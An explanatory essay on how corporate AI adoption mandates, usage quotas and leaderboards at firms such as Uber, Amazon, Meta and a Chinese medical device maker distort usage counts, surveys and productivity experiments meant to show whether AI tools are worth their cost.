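# How AI adoption quotas affect the evidence that AI tools are worth using

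## What AI adoption mandates require and what would show a tool's value

An AI adoption mandate is a commitment by an organisation's leaders that staff will use AI tools in their work. Some mandates only state an expectation, while others are quotas that set a number, such as the share of staff who must use a tool every week. The best-known examples come from technology companies in 2025 and 2026. Most concern software developers, whose AI assistants write code on request and can also work through whole tasks as "agents". The firms that issue these mandates must also decide whether the tools are worth paying for, and they rely largely on records that the mandate can alter. These records cover how much staff use the tools, how much they produce, what they report in surveys and what goes wrong.

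Uber, for example, encouraged its roughly 5,000 engineers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by their total AI use. Use rose until, according to the Miami Herald, 95% of the engineers used AI tools every month and AI generated 70% of the code they committed. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said the legal and marketing teams were using AI too, and thought the tools were giving employees "superpowers". But Angelo (2026) reported in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that Uber had also spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, could not connect the spending to better products. Macdonald said that perhaps more was shipping, but that it was very hard to get from the usage statistics to a claim like 25% more useful features for customers.

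Macdonald was right to hesitate, because a rise in use and output after a firm mandates AI doesn't show that the tool works. Use rises because the firm required it, and a leaderboard would raise the use of even a mediocre tool. Output can rise because the firm hired more people or because staff under pressure worked longer hours. Even if a team ships more code, that code may not include anything its customers wanted.

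### The forms a mandate takes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "mandate" to mean any top-down commitment to AI-driven productivity, from a stated expectation to enforced adoption. This broad definition is useful because a vague expectation from a chief executive can put as much pressure on people as a written rule.

In March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo that set an expectation of AI use but no numerical target. He posted it publicly on 7 April. Lütke wrote that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation" of everyone and that questions about AI use would be added to performance and peer reviews (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Teams that wanted to hire would first have to show that AI could not do the job (Nolan, 2025).

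Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave engineers a week to start using AI coding assistants and fired those who had not, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*. Engineers who missed the deadline could explain why to Armstrong on a Saturday, and Shibu (2025), in *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools*, adds that only those without a good reason lost their jobs. Coinbase also had a target of raising the AI-generated share of its new code from 33% to 50% by the end of September 2025.

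Whether Amazon has a mandate is less clear, because the company denies having one. In February 2026, Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* described a leadership goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, Amazon's in-house coding agent, and said adoption was closely tracked. The next month, Bansal (2026), in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, described a looser approach, based on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former employees. Dashboards displayed each team's AI use, but "every team treats it differently", and some managers aimed for at least 80% of their staff to use the tools each week. An Amazon spokesperson told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools." PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* carries a similar statement that Amazon tracks token use (the amount of text its AI models process) to understand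 cost and efficiency, and does not encourage it as a measure of developers' performance.

These accounts can all be true, because a company can have no central rule while a given manager runs a quota. The quality of the evidence depends mainly on what employees expect to happen if their numbers are low. One engineer told Bansal that the team's principal engineer checked the dashboard daily. Another employee said that the template for promotion documents now included a question about how the candidate had used AI. Amazon says it does not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations, but it had laid off 30,000 corporate staff in four months, and anxious employees may not rely on that assurance.

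Other employers have formally tied AI use to careers. In July 2025 the head of Amazon's Ring home-security business announced that employees applying for promotion there must describe their use of AI (Fortune, 2025). Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that its new review system offered the top performers bonuses of 200% or more.

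An output target, by contrast, sets how much work employees must produce but not how much they must use AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months with the help of AI. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it joins the main code.) The officer and his colleagues studied the company, which they do not name. A target like this presses engineers to raise their output figures instead of their logged AI use, and one would otherwise use those output figures to check whether the tool helps.

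### What "worth using" means

A tool is worth using if the firm does better with it than it would have done without it, after paying for everything the tool costs. As a formula:

V = (Y₁ − Y₀) − C

V is the tool's value over some period. Y₁ is the worth of what the staff achieve with the tool in that period, in terms the firm cares about, such as features that customers use. Y₀ is the worth of what the same staff would have achieved without it. C is the cost of licences, tokens and training, plus burdens on other people, such as colleagues who must review more code. C excludes losses that already reduce Y₁. For example, a day that an engineer spends repairing bad generated code already lowers Y₁, so including it in C would count it twice.

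Y₀ is hard to estimate because it is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. Suppose a team of 20 engineers shipped 100 features in the quarter before a mandate and 125 in the quarter after, each worth $20,000. The tools cost $180,000 in tokens, and extra reviewing by another team cost $50,000. If the manager uses the earlier quarter as Y₀, the tools produced 25 more features, worth $500,000, for a net gain of $270,000. But suppose the team had also just finished a long migration to new systems and would have shipped 115 features without the tools. The manager would observe the same numbers, but the tools would account for only 10 features, worth $200,000, and the firm would have lost $30,000.

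Estimating Y₀ requires a comparison group of people or tasks without the tool that closely resemble those with it. If users and non-users differed from the start, the comparison will suffer from selection bias. At the company with the output target, the developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues before they used it, by nearly two standard deviations in monthly pull requests. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have attributed this existing gap to the software. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with the same developer's earlier record, and used developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months to estimate how output was changing anyway.

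Selection also affects which tasks are measured, because people who are free to choose tend to use an assistant where they expect it to help. A supply chain engineer at Amazon told Bansal that the tools were useful in about one attempt in three. If use were voluntary, that engineer would presumably learn which tasks the tools helped with and stop trying them on the rest, and the average result would look excellent. That average would be accurate for the chosen tasks, but it would be a poor forecast of the results when an employer requires AI for everything.

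A mandate makes it harder to find a comparison group because everyone is meant to use the tool. The 5% of Uber's engineers who do not use AI in a given month are unlikely to resemble the other 95%. Coinbase dismissed some employees who had not used AI and who could have been part of a comparison group.

### The turn to spending caps

For about a year, the public argument over mandates was mostly about benefits, but in mid-2026 it shifted to costs. Agents use far more tokens per task than earlier assistants did, and Anthropic had switched from a flat fee to charging by use, so heavier use now meant a higher bill. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026) that clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000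 developers, or $48 million a year. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), another consultant described a client that had set no limits on its employees' Claude licences and spent half a billion dollars in one month.

Several firms that had urged heavy use then began to restrict it:

- Uber limited every employee to $1,500 a month in tokens for each AI coding tool, as a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) on 2 June.
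- Meta told about 6,000 staff in June that it was building a system to track AI spending in real time, set budgets and limit tokens, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). The memo came "just weeks after" Meta had pushed staff to adopt the tools, as Mann (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, noted.
- AT&T began to limit some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The Information reported this from a person at the company, and added that Walmart had capped use too.
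- Microsoft gave its divisions token budget targets from July and made a cheaper model the default for internal use, according to TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*.

The tightening continued in October, when Apple cut some engineers' daily AI allowance from $300 to $200, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). The report comes from a minor outlet and may be wrong.

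The caps are weak evidence that the tools had failed. A company can cap spending because further use isn't worth the money, even if most of the earlier use was. Uber's overspending was also partly a forecasting error. Willison (2026) points out that the company would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Microsoft's decision in May to cancel most of its Claude Code licences is even harder to interpret, because the company moved the engineers to a Copilot product of its own.

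Willison instead takes Uber's cap as a hint of how much the company thinks the tools are worth. An engineer using two tools up to the cap would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for its software engineers in the United States. Uber probably wouldn't allow that much spending on tools it thought were useless. But the cap is only a limit, and Uber may have chosen it for budgetary reasons without measuring any benefit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, had suggested a much higher benchmark, saying that an engineer paid $500,000 should be using $250,000 of tokens. Neither ratio is an estimate of Y₁ − Y₀.

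The caps show that these firms no longer accept consumption as proof of benefit, and some executives have said so. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that token usage alone "is not a measure of impact of any kind". The engineering institution IET reported that Macdonald wanted Uber's engineering organisation to weigh token costs against headcount. This is a sensible way to think about C, since money spent on tokens could have paid for engineers. Jay Parikh, an executive vice president at Microsoft, set the goal of "more impact per token". That is a better goal than using more tokens, but a team that divides everything it shipped by the tokens it used still credits the tool with work that people would have done without it.

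Usage caps also distort the evidence. A drop in use after a cap does not indicate whether the tool got worse. People under a cap will probably give up their least valuable uses first, so the average benefit per token should rise even if the tool has not changed.

### The evidence a firm has

Firms judge AI tools from four kinds of evidence, and each bears on a different part of the formula.

Usage counts record activity, such as queries, active days, accepted lines of code and tokens. They are precise and easy to collect, but they measure neither Y₁ nor Y₀. In a workplace with no pressure to use a tool, they carry some information about its value, because people tend to stop using things that don't help them. Pressure weakens that inference. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon said 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, in a statement meant to show that teams still relied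 mainly on the in-house tool. Amazon had by then set its reported goal of 80% and restricted the use of Claude Code, a rival, so the 83% figure can't establish that engineers like Kiro, though they may well.

Output comparisons compare work done with the tool to work done without it. They come closest to Y₁ − Y₀ when the comparison group is sound. Their other weakness is that the chosen measure can miss some of the tool's effects. He et al. treat the number of pull requests as only a proxy for productivity, and the count at their company left out the extra work for reviewers, which belongs in C.

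Self-reports are people's own estimates of how much the tool helps. Amazon's spokesperson relied on them when telling Bansal that the "vast majority" of teams were getting a lot of value from AI. Employees can sometimes see things that aren't logged, such as a tedious search avoided. But the estimate requires each person to imagine Y₀, and people do this badly or with an audience in mind. One Amazon engineer told Bansal that a teammate had announced that an AI agent saved about a week of work on a feature, but the code review contained dozens of comments from colleagues pointing out basic problems.

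Incident records cover failures in running systems, such as outages, which can happen long after the code has shipped. Someone has to decide what caused each failure, and that judgment can be disputed. For example, Amazon and the press have disagreed over whether AI caused an interruption to an Amazon service in December 2025.

All four are exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once it is made a target. A measure is useful while it tracks what one cares about, and it usually does so because nobody has a reason to change it separately. Before a quota, an engineer who queried an assistant 200 times in a month probably found it helpful. After a quota of 200 queries, the same count may show only that the engineer knows the rule. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared token counts with lines of code, which software companies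 once used to measure programmers' productivity and later abandoned. It is well documented that developers pad their usage counts. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at several large companies who burn tokens on purpose, and Amazon employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a leaderboard.

### Two views of what a mandate does to the evidence

One view is that a mandate corrupts the evidence of a tool's value by giving employees reasons to run queries they do not need, credit AI with work they did themselves, and answer surveys warmly when their manager wants enthusiasm. On this view, the firm's numbers improve, but it knows less than before about whether the tool helps. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who directs a programme on AI and the future of work at Emory University, told Bansal that forcing tools on employees usually backfires because they generally know better than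 management which tools help them.

The opposite view, which draws on Lütke's memo, is that a mandate can improve the evidence. Lütke thought that many people give up on AI after one prompt fails to get them what they wanted. He wrote that using AI well is a skill to be learned by "using it a lot" (The American Bazaar, 2025). If this is right, voluntary use understates what the tool could do for people who quit too early, and it overstates what the tool does across all work, because enthusiasts try it on tasks that suit it. A mandate adds evidence from sceptics and from tasks that suit the tool less well. An engineer who succeeds with the tool one time in three knows more about it than someone who never opened it, and the firm would learn a good deal from the failures too, provided that people feel free to report them.

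Alex Imas, an economist at Chicago Booth, told Bansal that encouragement and training from management are among the best predictors of whether employees adopt AI and feel that it makes them more productive. Employees who get this support may become more skilled and notice the improvement, or they may learn what their managers would like to hear.

The two views predict different things. If staff are learning, their results should keep improving with practice, including on outcomes that nobody has made a target. Much of the use should also continue after the pressure ends, unless the firm caps it at the same time. If staff are using the tool only to meet the quota, use should jump at the deadline, cluster just above the quota, and fall once the firm stops counting. A firm may well see both patterns at once, because the same mandate can get a reluctant engineer to learn the tool and lead a colleague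 to pad the count.

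## Why usage counts lose meaning when use is required

Employers required staff to use new software long before AI assistants existed, and information systems researchers have studied what usage figures mean when use is required. Most of this research starts from the technology acceptance model, in which two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. The beliefs are perceived usefulness, which is how much the person thinks the system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use, which is how little effort they think using it would take.

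*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) developed two six-question scales, one for perceived usefulness and one for perceived ease of use, and tested them on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in future. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Perceived usefulness therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in reported current use (0.63 squared). *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) found that usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a program after 14 weeks. What users thought other people wanted them to do had no effect on those intentions.

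Most of the early studies looked at people who were free to ignore the software. In that setting, a usage count roughly measures what people think of a tool, though they can misjudge it, especially if they have never tried it.

### Studies of compulsory systems

*Explaining the Role of User Participation in Information System Use* (Hartwick and Barki, 1994) compared people who had to use a new system with people who could choose. According to Kaasbøll's (2005) lecture notes on the paper, 293 of the 1,059 prospective users approached in Canada gave usable replies before the systems were developed, and 127 did after the systems were in place. The comparison used 62 mandatory and 58 voluntary users. Among the mandatory users, the factor that mattered was the subjective norm, meaning a person's belief that others want them to do something. Taking part in the system's development made no difference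 to their use of it, whereas voluntary users who had taken responsibility during development used the system more.

*Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002), a field study in banking, found that the relationships in the acceptance models differ when staff have no choice. Three of the researchers had described what was probably an earlier stage of the same project in *Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations* (1997). A holding company had bought nearly 30 banks and was moving them all to common hardware and software, and the researchers were surveying about 2,000 employees at 20 of them. A teller in that position uses the new system whatever they think of it, because the old one is gone.

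*Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a literature review, argues that usage figures may not represent how people feel about a system they have to use. This comes close to saying that required use reveals nothing about what users think, but the best data on the question support a narrower conclusion.

*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) followed 215 employees at four organisations for six months as each organisation introduced a new system. At two of them, 119 employees could choose whether to use it. At the other two, 58 bank analysts had to assess accounts with a portfolio analyser, and 38 accountants in public administration had to keep the books on a new accounting system. Employees rated how voluntary their use was on a seven-point scale, and the first group averaged about 6.5 and the second about 1.5. The researchers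 surveyed everyone after training, after one month and after three months, and used system logs to measure how much time they spent using the system.

The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how strongly one thing predicts another when the model holds other factors constant. A coefficient of zero means no relationship.

| Relationship | When measured | Voluntary users | Mandatory users |
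|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness and intention | After training | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| | One month | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| | Three months | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Subjective norm and intention | After training | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| | One month | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | Three months | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Intention and logged use in the following period | After training | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| | One month | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| | Three months | 0.58 | 0.56 |

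Right after training, employees who had to use the system based their intention to use it partly on what others expected (the "subjective norm"), and usefulness counted for less than it did among volunteers. The 0.20 is the only statistically significant figure for subjective norm in the table. Venkatesh and colleagues explain this as compliance, in which a person gives in to social pressure without changing their mind about the system. After three months the two groups looked almost the same. In both, employees who found the system useful intended to use it more, and those who intended to use it more spent more time on it.

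The likely reason is that employers required the analysts to use the portfolio analyser for their assessments, while the researchers measured how long they used it. Nothing in the study suggests that the analysts had to spend a set number of hours on it, so time spent could still vary with their opinion of it. Time spent could also vary with workload, since an analyst who expects to assess many accounts will both intend to use the analyser a lot and do so. Even so, the logs contained information that a record of who had used the system would have lost.

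A small hospital study supports this reading. Rawstorne, Jayasuriya and Caputi (2000), in *Issues in Predicting and Explaining Usage Behaviors with the Technology Acceptance Model*, studied 61 nurses who had to use a computerised patient care system. The researchers argued that whether a nurse used the system was useless as a measure, because almost every nurse would. They instead asked about three uses of the electronic care plans, within two weeks of the mandate and again two to four months later. Nurses who had thought the system useful were more likely to report using it to plan care and teach students, but their opinion did not predict whether they updated the plans as changes occurred. In interviews, some nurses said they left updates until the end of the shift because this was more efficient. The nurses reported their own behaviour, and the researchers lost track of more than half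 of the original 138, so the results are only suggestive.

Users' opinions of a tool can also get worse while its use stays compulsory. Ojiako and colleagues found in *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* that stockbrokers in Africa developed an increasingly negative view of a system they had to use. A record of who was using the system would not have shown this change.

A mandate mainly makes the quantity it fixes less informative. If everyone must use a system, the share of people who use it no longer shows whether they find it useful, but their hours of use still may. AI adoption quotas damage the evidence more than older mandates did because many of them fix the amount of use, which firms then cite to show that the tool is valuable.

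### A simple model of padding

Suppose a worker would make n useful queries in a month if left alone, and the employer sets a quota of Q. If n is already above Q, the quota changes nothing and the log records n. If n is below Q, the worker can make up the difference with pointless queries or accept the risk of a penalty. Let c be the cost to the worker of each pointless query, in time and tedium, and let P be the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The worker pads when

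c × (Q − n) < P

and the log then records max(n, Q), the larger of the two numbers.

Suppose three workers have a use for 20, 80 and 250 queries respectively, and a quota requires each to make at least 200. If all three comply, the log records 200, 200 and 250. The third worker has 12.5 times as much use for the tool as the first, but logs only 1.25 times as many queries. The first two look identical, although the second has four times as much use for the tool as the first. The total rises from 350 queries to 650, and the extra 300 are made only to meet the quota.

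The log also becomes bad at showing change. Suppose the tool gets worse, or the firm's work shifts away from what it does well, and every worker's useful demand halves, to 10, 40 and 125 queries. All three now record 200. Useful queries have fallen by 50%, but the recorded total has fallen only from 650 to 600, or about 8%, which a manager would probably attribute to holidays.

Weak penalties distort the counts differently. If workers will make up to 150 pointless queries to avoid the expected penalty, the worker who needs 80 queries will add 120 to reach the quota of 200. The worker who needs 20 would have to add 180 and so won't bother. The log then shows 20, 200 and 250 queries, and a fourfold difference between the first two workers has become tenfold. Someone reading the log might think the firm had one stubborn holdout and two enthusiasts.

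The model assumes that the quota doesn't change useful demand, but the kind of practice Lütke hoped for would raise n. It also classes every query as either useful or pointless, when many real queries are partly useful. Still, it predicts two patterns that a firm can check for in its own logs. Workers' monthly totals should cluster at the quota, and usage should jump at the end of the month. Workers don't know early in the month how many useful queries they will make, so those who are only trying to comply are likely to wait and then fill the gap.

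### The 200-query rule at a medical device firm

*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026) describes a Chinese manufacturer that tried almost exactly this experiment. The company, given the pseudonym MedTech Corp, makes cardiovascular devices. It had revenue of about 6 billion yuan in 2024 and employs nearly 9,000 people, more than 2,000 of them in sales.

The company built an internal assistant on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and tuned it with its own technical documents, customer service records and regulatory archives. The case study reports that the assistant could produce a market research report in a few minutes, a 90% saving in time, and that emails drafted with its help raised response rates from 30% to 55%. It does not explain how these gains were measured. Even so, monthly use per employee was close to zero.

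On 31 March 2025 the chief executive's office ordered all staff outside the production lines to make at least 200 "effective" queries a month. Anyone who made fewer than 180, or 90% of the target, would get a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan (about $28) for repeated failure.

Both predictions of the padding model came true. A large share of employees recorded exactly 200 queries, and use stayed low early in the month, then surged in the last few days. The bunching at 200 was slightly odd, since a worker who cared only about the penalty would have stopped at 180. Employees may have wanted a margin in case some queries did not count as effective, or they may have remembered the number in the announcement.

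Employees complained about the time it took to generate 200 queries, and in July the company cut the target to 100. The bunching moved to 100 and the end-of-month surge flattened. Total queries fell, but employees repeated the same question less often and a larger share of their queries related to their work. Gong and colleagues describe this as better-quality interaction.

It was an improvement, but it doesn't follow that anyone used the assistant better. The three workers from the model show why:

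| | Useful queries | Recorded, quota of 200 | Recorded, quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Second worker | 80 | 200 | 100 |
| Third worker | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 450 |
| Useful share of total | | 54% | 78% |

The useful share rises from 54% to 78% because the lower quota removes padding, even though employees make no additional useful queries. Less padding saves time and computing power, but MedTech's figures would look much the same whether or not its employees had learned anything.

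Gong and colleagues then compared queries with sales performance for a subsample of the sales staff. Employees who made more queries in total had lower sales, while those who made more work-relevant queries did better. They conclude that padding displaced productive work and reduced the company's sales, and that the assistant can raise performance when people use it properly.

The correlations also fit other explanations. A salesperson having a bad month has more free time for padding and more reason to fear a warning. A conscientious salesperson may sell more and ask more sensible questions, without the questions causing the sales. The time lost to padding may also have been too small to affect sales much. If a pointless query takes 30 seconds, 180 of them take an hour and a half, less than 1% of a working month. At two minutes each, they would take six hours, or 3% to 4%, which would make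 a noticeable effect on sales more plausible.

Among employees who recorded exactly 200 queries, each extra relevant query means one fewer padded query. Their data therefore can't separate the benefit of relevant queries from the harm of padded ones.

MedTech is also a single anonymous firm. Gong and colleagues publish no regression tables, so readers can't judge how large the correlations are or what they controlled for. The bunching and the surge are much stronger evidence than the sales results, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason why so many people would need exactly 200 answers a month, and then exactly 100 once the rule changed.

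### Tokenmaxxing and the leaderboards

Technology companies have seen similar behaviour on a much larger scale. "Tokenmaxxing" means running AI tasks mainly to raise one's usage count, which for coding agents is usually measured in tokens. It is easier than typing 200 queries, because an agent can use many tokens while its user does something else.

Amazon's management set the goal of 80% weekly use, but the company says a group of employees built its best-known leaderboard, Kirorank, to raise awareness of what AI could do. Kirorank scored people on their activity in Kiro. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, the company called it a beta dashboard that was "not a formal or approved tool". Some employees set agents to do needless work to climb the ranking, and Amazon shut it down in May 2026. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that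 its creators meant well but that the padding had raised costs, and he asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

The weekly target and the ranking distort different figures. A developer can meet a weekly target with one query, so the target inflates the share of people who count as users but gives them little reason to pad their token counts. A ranking gives developers a reason to keep padding, because a rival can always use more. In the model, the target makes light users harder to tell apart without affecting heavy use, while the ranking makes the highest counts the least trustworthy.

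*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that, despite Amazon's assurance that token use would not affect performance reviews, several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching it, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. *Voluntary Use of Information Technology* (2017), a review of the research, distinguishes intended from perceived voluntariness. Amazon may well have intended token use to be voluntary, but P in the padding model depends on what workers believe.

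Meta's leaderboard was also built by an employee. Called "Claudeonomics", it covered more than 85,000 people and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens, or about 700 million each. Gergely calculates that these would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and that Meta may have paid more than $100 million even with discounts. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts. The board was taken down in April, soon after The Information reported on it.

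Meta had no official ranking, but its leaders were not indifferent to token use. Bosworth told Forbes that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". He added, "Keep doing it. No limit." One very productive engineer who uses a lot of tokens is poor evidence that heavy token use makes engineers productive, but employees could still reasonably take the remark as advice. Bosworth later told staff that tokens do not measure impact.

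One Meta engineer told Gergely of a suspicion that the leaderboard was really meant to generate records of heavy agent use, which could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, high usage would have been worth something to Meta regardless of what the work produced. However, an employee set up the leaderboard, which casts some doubt on this theory.

An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely that management set minimum spending of $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. A desktop widget showed each developer's spending next to these minimums and updated every 15 minutes. Developers could also look up what their colleagues had spent, and many used this to find the average and aim slightly above it. The average then becomes a quota that rises as people try to exceed it. If everyone spends 5% more than last month's average, the average rises by about 80% in a year, even if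 none of the extra spending goes to useful tasks.

A fairly new Microsoft engineer described padding their AI usage even though there was no stated quota. The engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features that nobody planned to build, and used the agent for jobs that were quicker to do by hand. They wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". A worker who doesn't know the threshold may pad more than one who does, to be safe.

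After closing Kirorank, Amazon turned to a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to fake than token counts, because the code has to be deployed. But engineers can also inflate counts of finished work, for instance by splitting one change into several. At the company that ordered a doubling of pull requests, He and colleagues had to check for this.

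### The case for usage targets

MedTech's experience also supports the case for a quota. Before the rule, its employees hardly used the assistant, and a count near zero is almost as hard to interpret as a count of exactly 200, because the assistant may have been no good or nobody may have tried it. The technology acceptance model can't resolve this, since people who have never opened a tool still have opinions about its usefulness, and those opinions keep them from finding out. The quota at least produced some work-relevant queries that the company could examine.

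Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's tokenmaxxing unhealthy but made a similar point to Roytburg. He said people are rigid in how they work and most won't try something new without an incentive. Conaway (2026) agrees in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* that a team can't benefit from AI it doesn't use, and that tracking use can push hesitant developers to experiment. Conaway writes for DORA, a research programme on software teams. DORA's survey found that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all.

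Older research gives this argument some support. Lou, McClanahan and Holden (1997), in *Mandatory Use of Electronic Mail and User Acceptance*, studied an organisation that required its staff to use email. They found that use and satisfaction were in line with earlier findings on email systems, and concluded that a mandate can be an appropriate way to introduce such a system. The results from Venkatesh and colleagues are also encouraging, since social pressure had stopped shaping intentions by the third month and usefulness mattered as much as it did among volunteers. But email becomes more useful as more colleagues use it, which is less true of an AI assistant. There is also evidence against the argument. University of Arkansas researchers expected that making a new software development method compulsory would strengthen employees' intention to use it, but *Don't Tell Me What To Do!* reports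 that it didn't.

Shopify is the main example of a company that displayed token use and was happy with the result. In 2025 it had a leaderboard celebrating the heaviest users, which it later renamed a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, talks to the top spenders about what they are doing, which would make inflating usage embarrassing. Gergely judges that the approach worked well, but the account comes largely from Thawar, who ran it.

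These arguments justify getting people to try a tool, but they are a much weaker defence of high quotas. Someone who has made 20 serious attempts in a month has probably learned most of what they could in that time about whether the tool suits their work, and another 180 queries on the last afternoon won't add much. MedTech could have asked for a handful of documented attempts at real tasks, which would have given it fewer but better records.

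### What a raw count can still show

A token count is still a good measure of cost, even when a firm can't use it to judge what it gets in return, because AI providers charge the same rate for tokens used to pad the count as for useful ones. Unusual counts can also help a firm find technical faults. Shopify automatically cuts off a user's access when their spending spikes within a day, and has caught runaway agents and found bugs in its own infrastructure this way.

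Very low counts are informative if the penalty is real. Someone who records no use at all, despite warnings and fines, may lack access to the tool, have work it can't help with, or object to it strongly enough to accept the penalty. A manager would do well to find out which. High counts are informative when there is a quota but nobody gains from exceeding it. At MedTech, an employee who made 400 queries under the 200-query rule had no obvious reason to make the last 200 unless they were useful. The same count on a leaderboard would mean little, though it could still identify people worth talking to. Conaway suggests that some heavy users will have developed methods they could teach others, but also reports that developers have kept their best prompts to themselves to outrank their colleagues, so these users may be reluctant to share.

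Firms can learn more from the pattern of use than from the total. A spike at the quota or a rush before the deadline indicates padding, while steady use through the month, on varied questions, is better evidence of real use. Breaking the figures down by type of task also helps, because people under the same mandate can adopt a tool for one job and avoid it for another, as the nurses' care plans showed. Conaway recommends counting tokens by team, application or use case, arguing that company-wide totals are meaningless and individual scores do harm.

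Changing the quota can recover some of the lost information. If a firm lowers its quota from 200 queries a month to 100, a worker with real use for 150 can drop from 200 to 150, and the log then shows the true figure. A worker who drops to 100 probably has real use for 100 or fewer. At MedTech the bunching moved to the new quota, which suggests that many of the employees who had recorded 200 queries a month had real use for no more than half of them.

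## How mandates change the comparisons in productivity experiments

An experiment can measure how much time a tool saves, which even a reliable usage log can't. But a mandate changes who uses the tool and for which tasks, so it can change the experiment's result even when the tool stays the same.

### One tool, four answers

Suppose a firm has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. An AI tool cuts half of them to 5 hours each but lengthens the other half to 12, because correcting its mistakes takes longer than doing the work by hand.

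| What the firm measures | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 tasks for which staff who choose well use AI | 500 | 250 | 50% saved |
| All 100 tasks, with the same staff choosing | 1,000 | 750 | 25% saved |
| All 100 tasks, with AI compulsory | 1,000 | 850 | 15% saved |
| An experiment from which staff withhold the 50 tasks that suit AI | 500 | 600 | 20% longer |

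All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Staff who use AI only on the tasks that suit it halve the time those tasks take. This saves the firm 25% of its total hours, because its other 50 tasks still take 10 hours each. If the firm makes AI compulsory, staff spend 100 more hours on the tasks they used to do by hand, and the saving falls to 15%. The slowdown comes from an experiment in which staff submit tasks and each is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Staff don't submit the tasks they would hate to do by hand, so the experiment tests the tool only on tasks it does badly.

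Staff can spoil the result by withholding only some of the good tasks. If they keep back 30 of the 50 good tasks, the remaining 70 tasks take 700 hours with or without AI, so the experiment shows no effect.

A manager who sees the 50% figure and makes AI compulsory might expect to save 500 hours. The firm would save only 150, which is 100 fewer than when staff could choose. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns that its analysis of coding agents' transcripts probably overstates the overall gain in the same way, because people choose which tasks to give to AI.

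Compulsory use looks bad in this example only because the staff choose so well when to use AI. If they picked 50 tasks at random, they would save 7.5%, and a mandate would double that saving. Real people's choices fall between these two cases. METR's trial in early 2025 found that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Finding out which tasks a mandate should cover is also hard. In most experiments, people do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers can't compare the two times for the same task. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated from METR's early-2025 data that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The same average effect could come from a tool that helps a little on nearly every task or from one that helps a lot on a few, and a blanket mandate makes much more sense for the first kind of tool.

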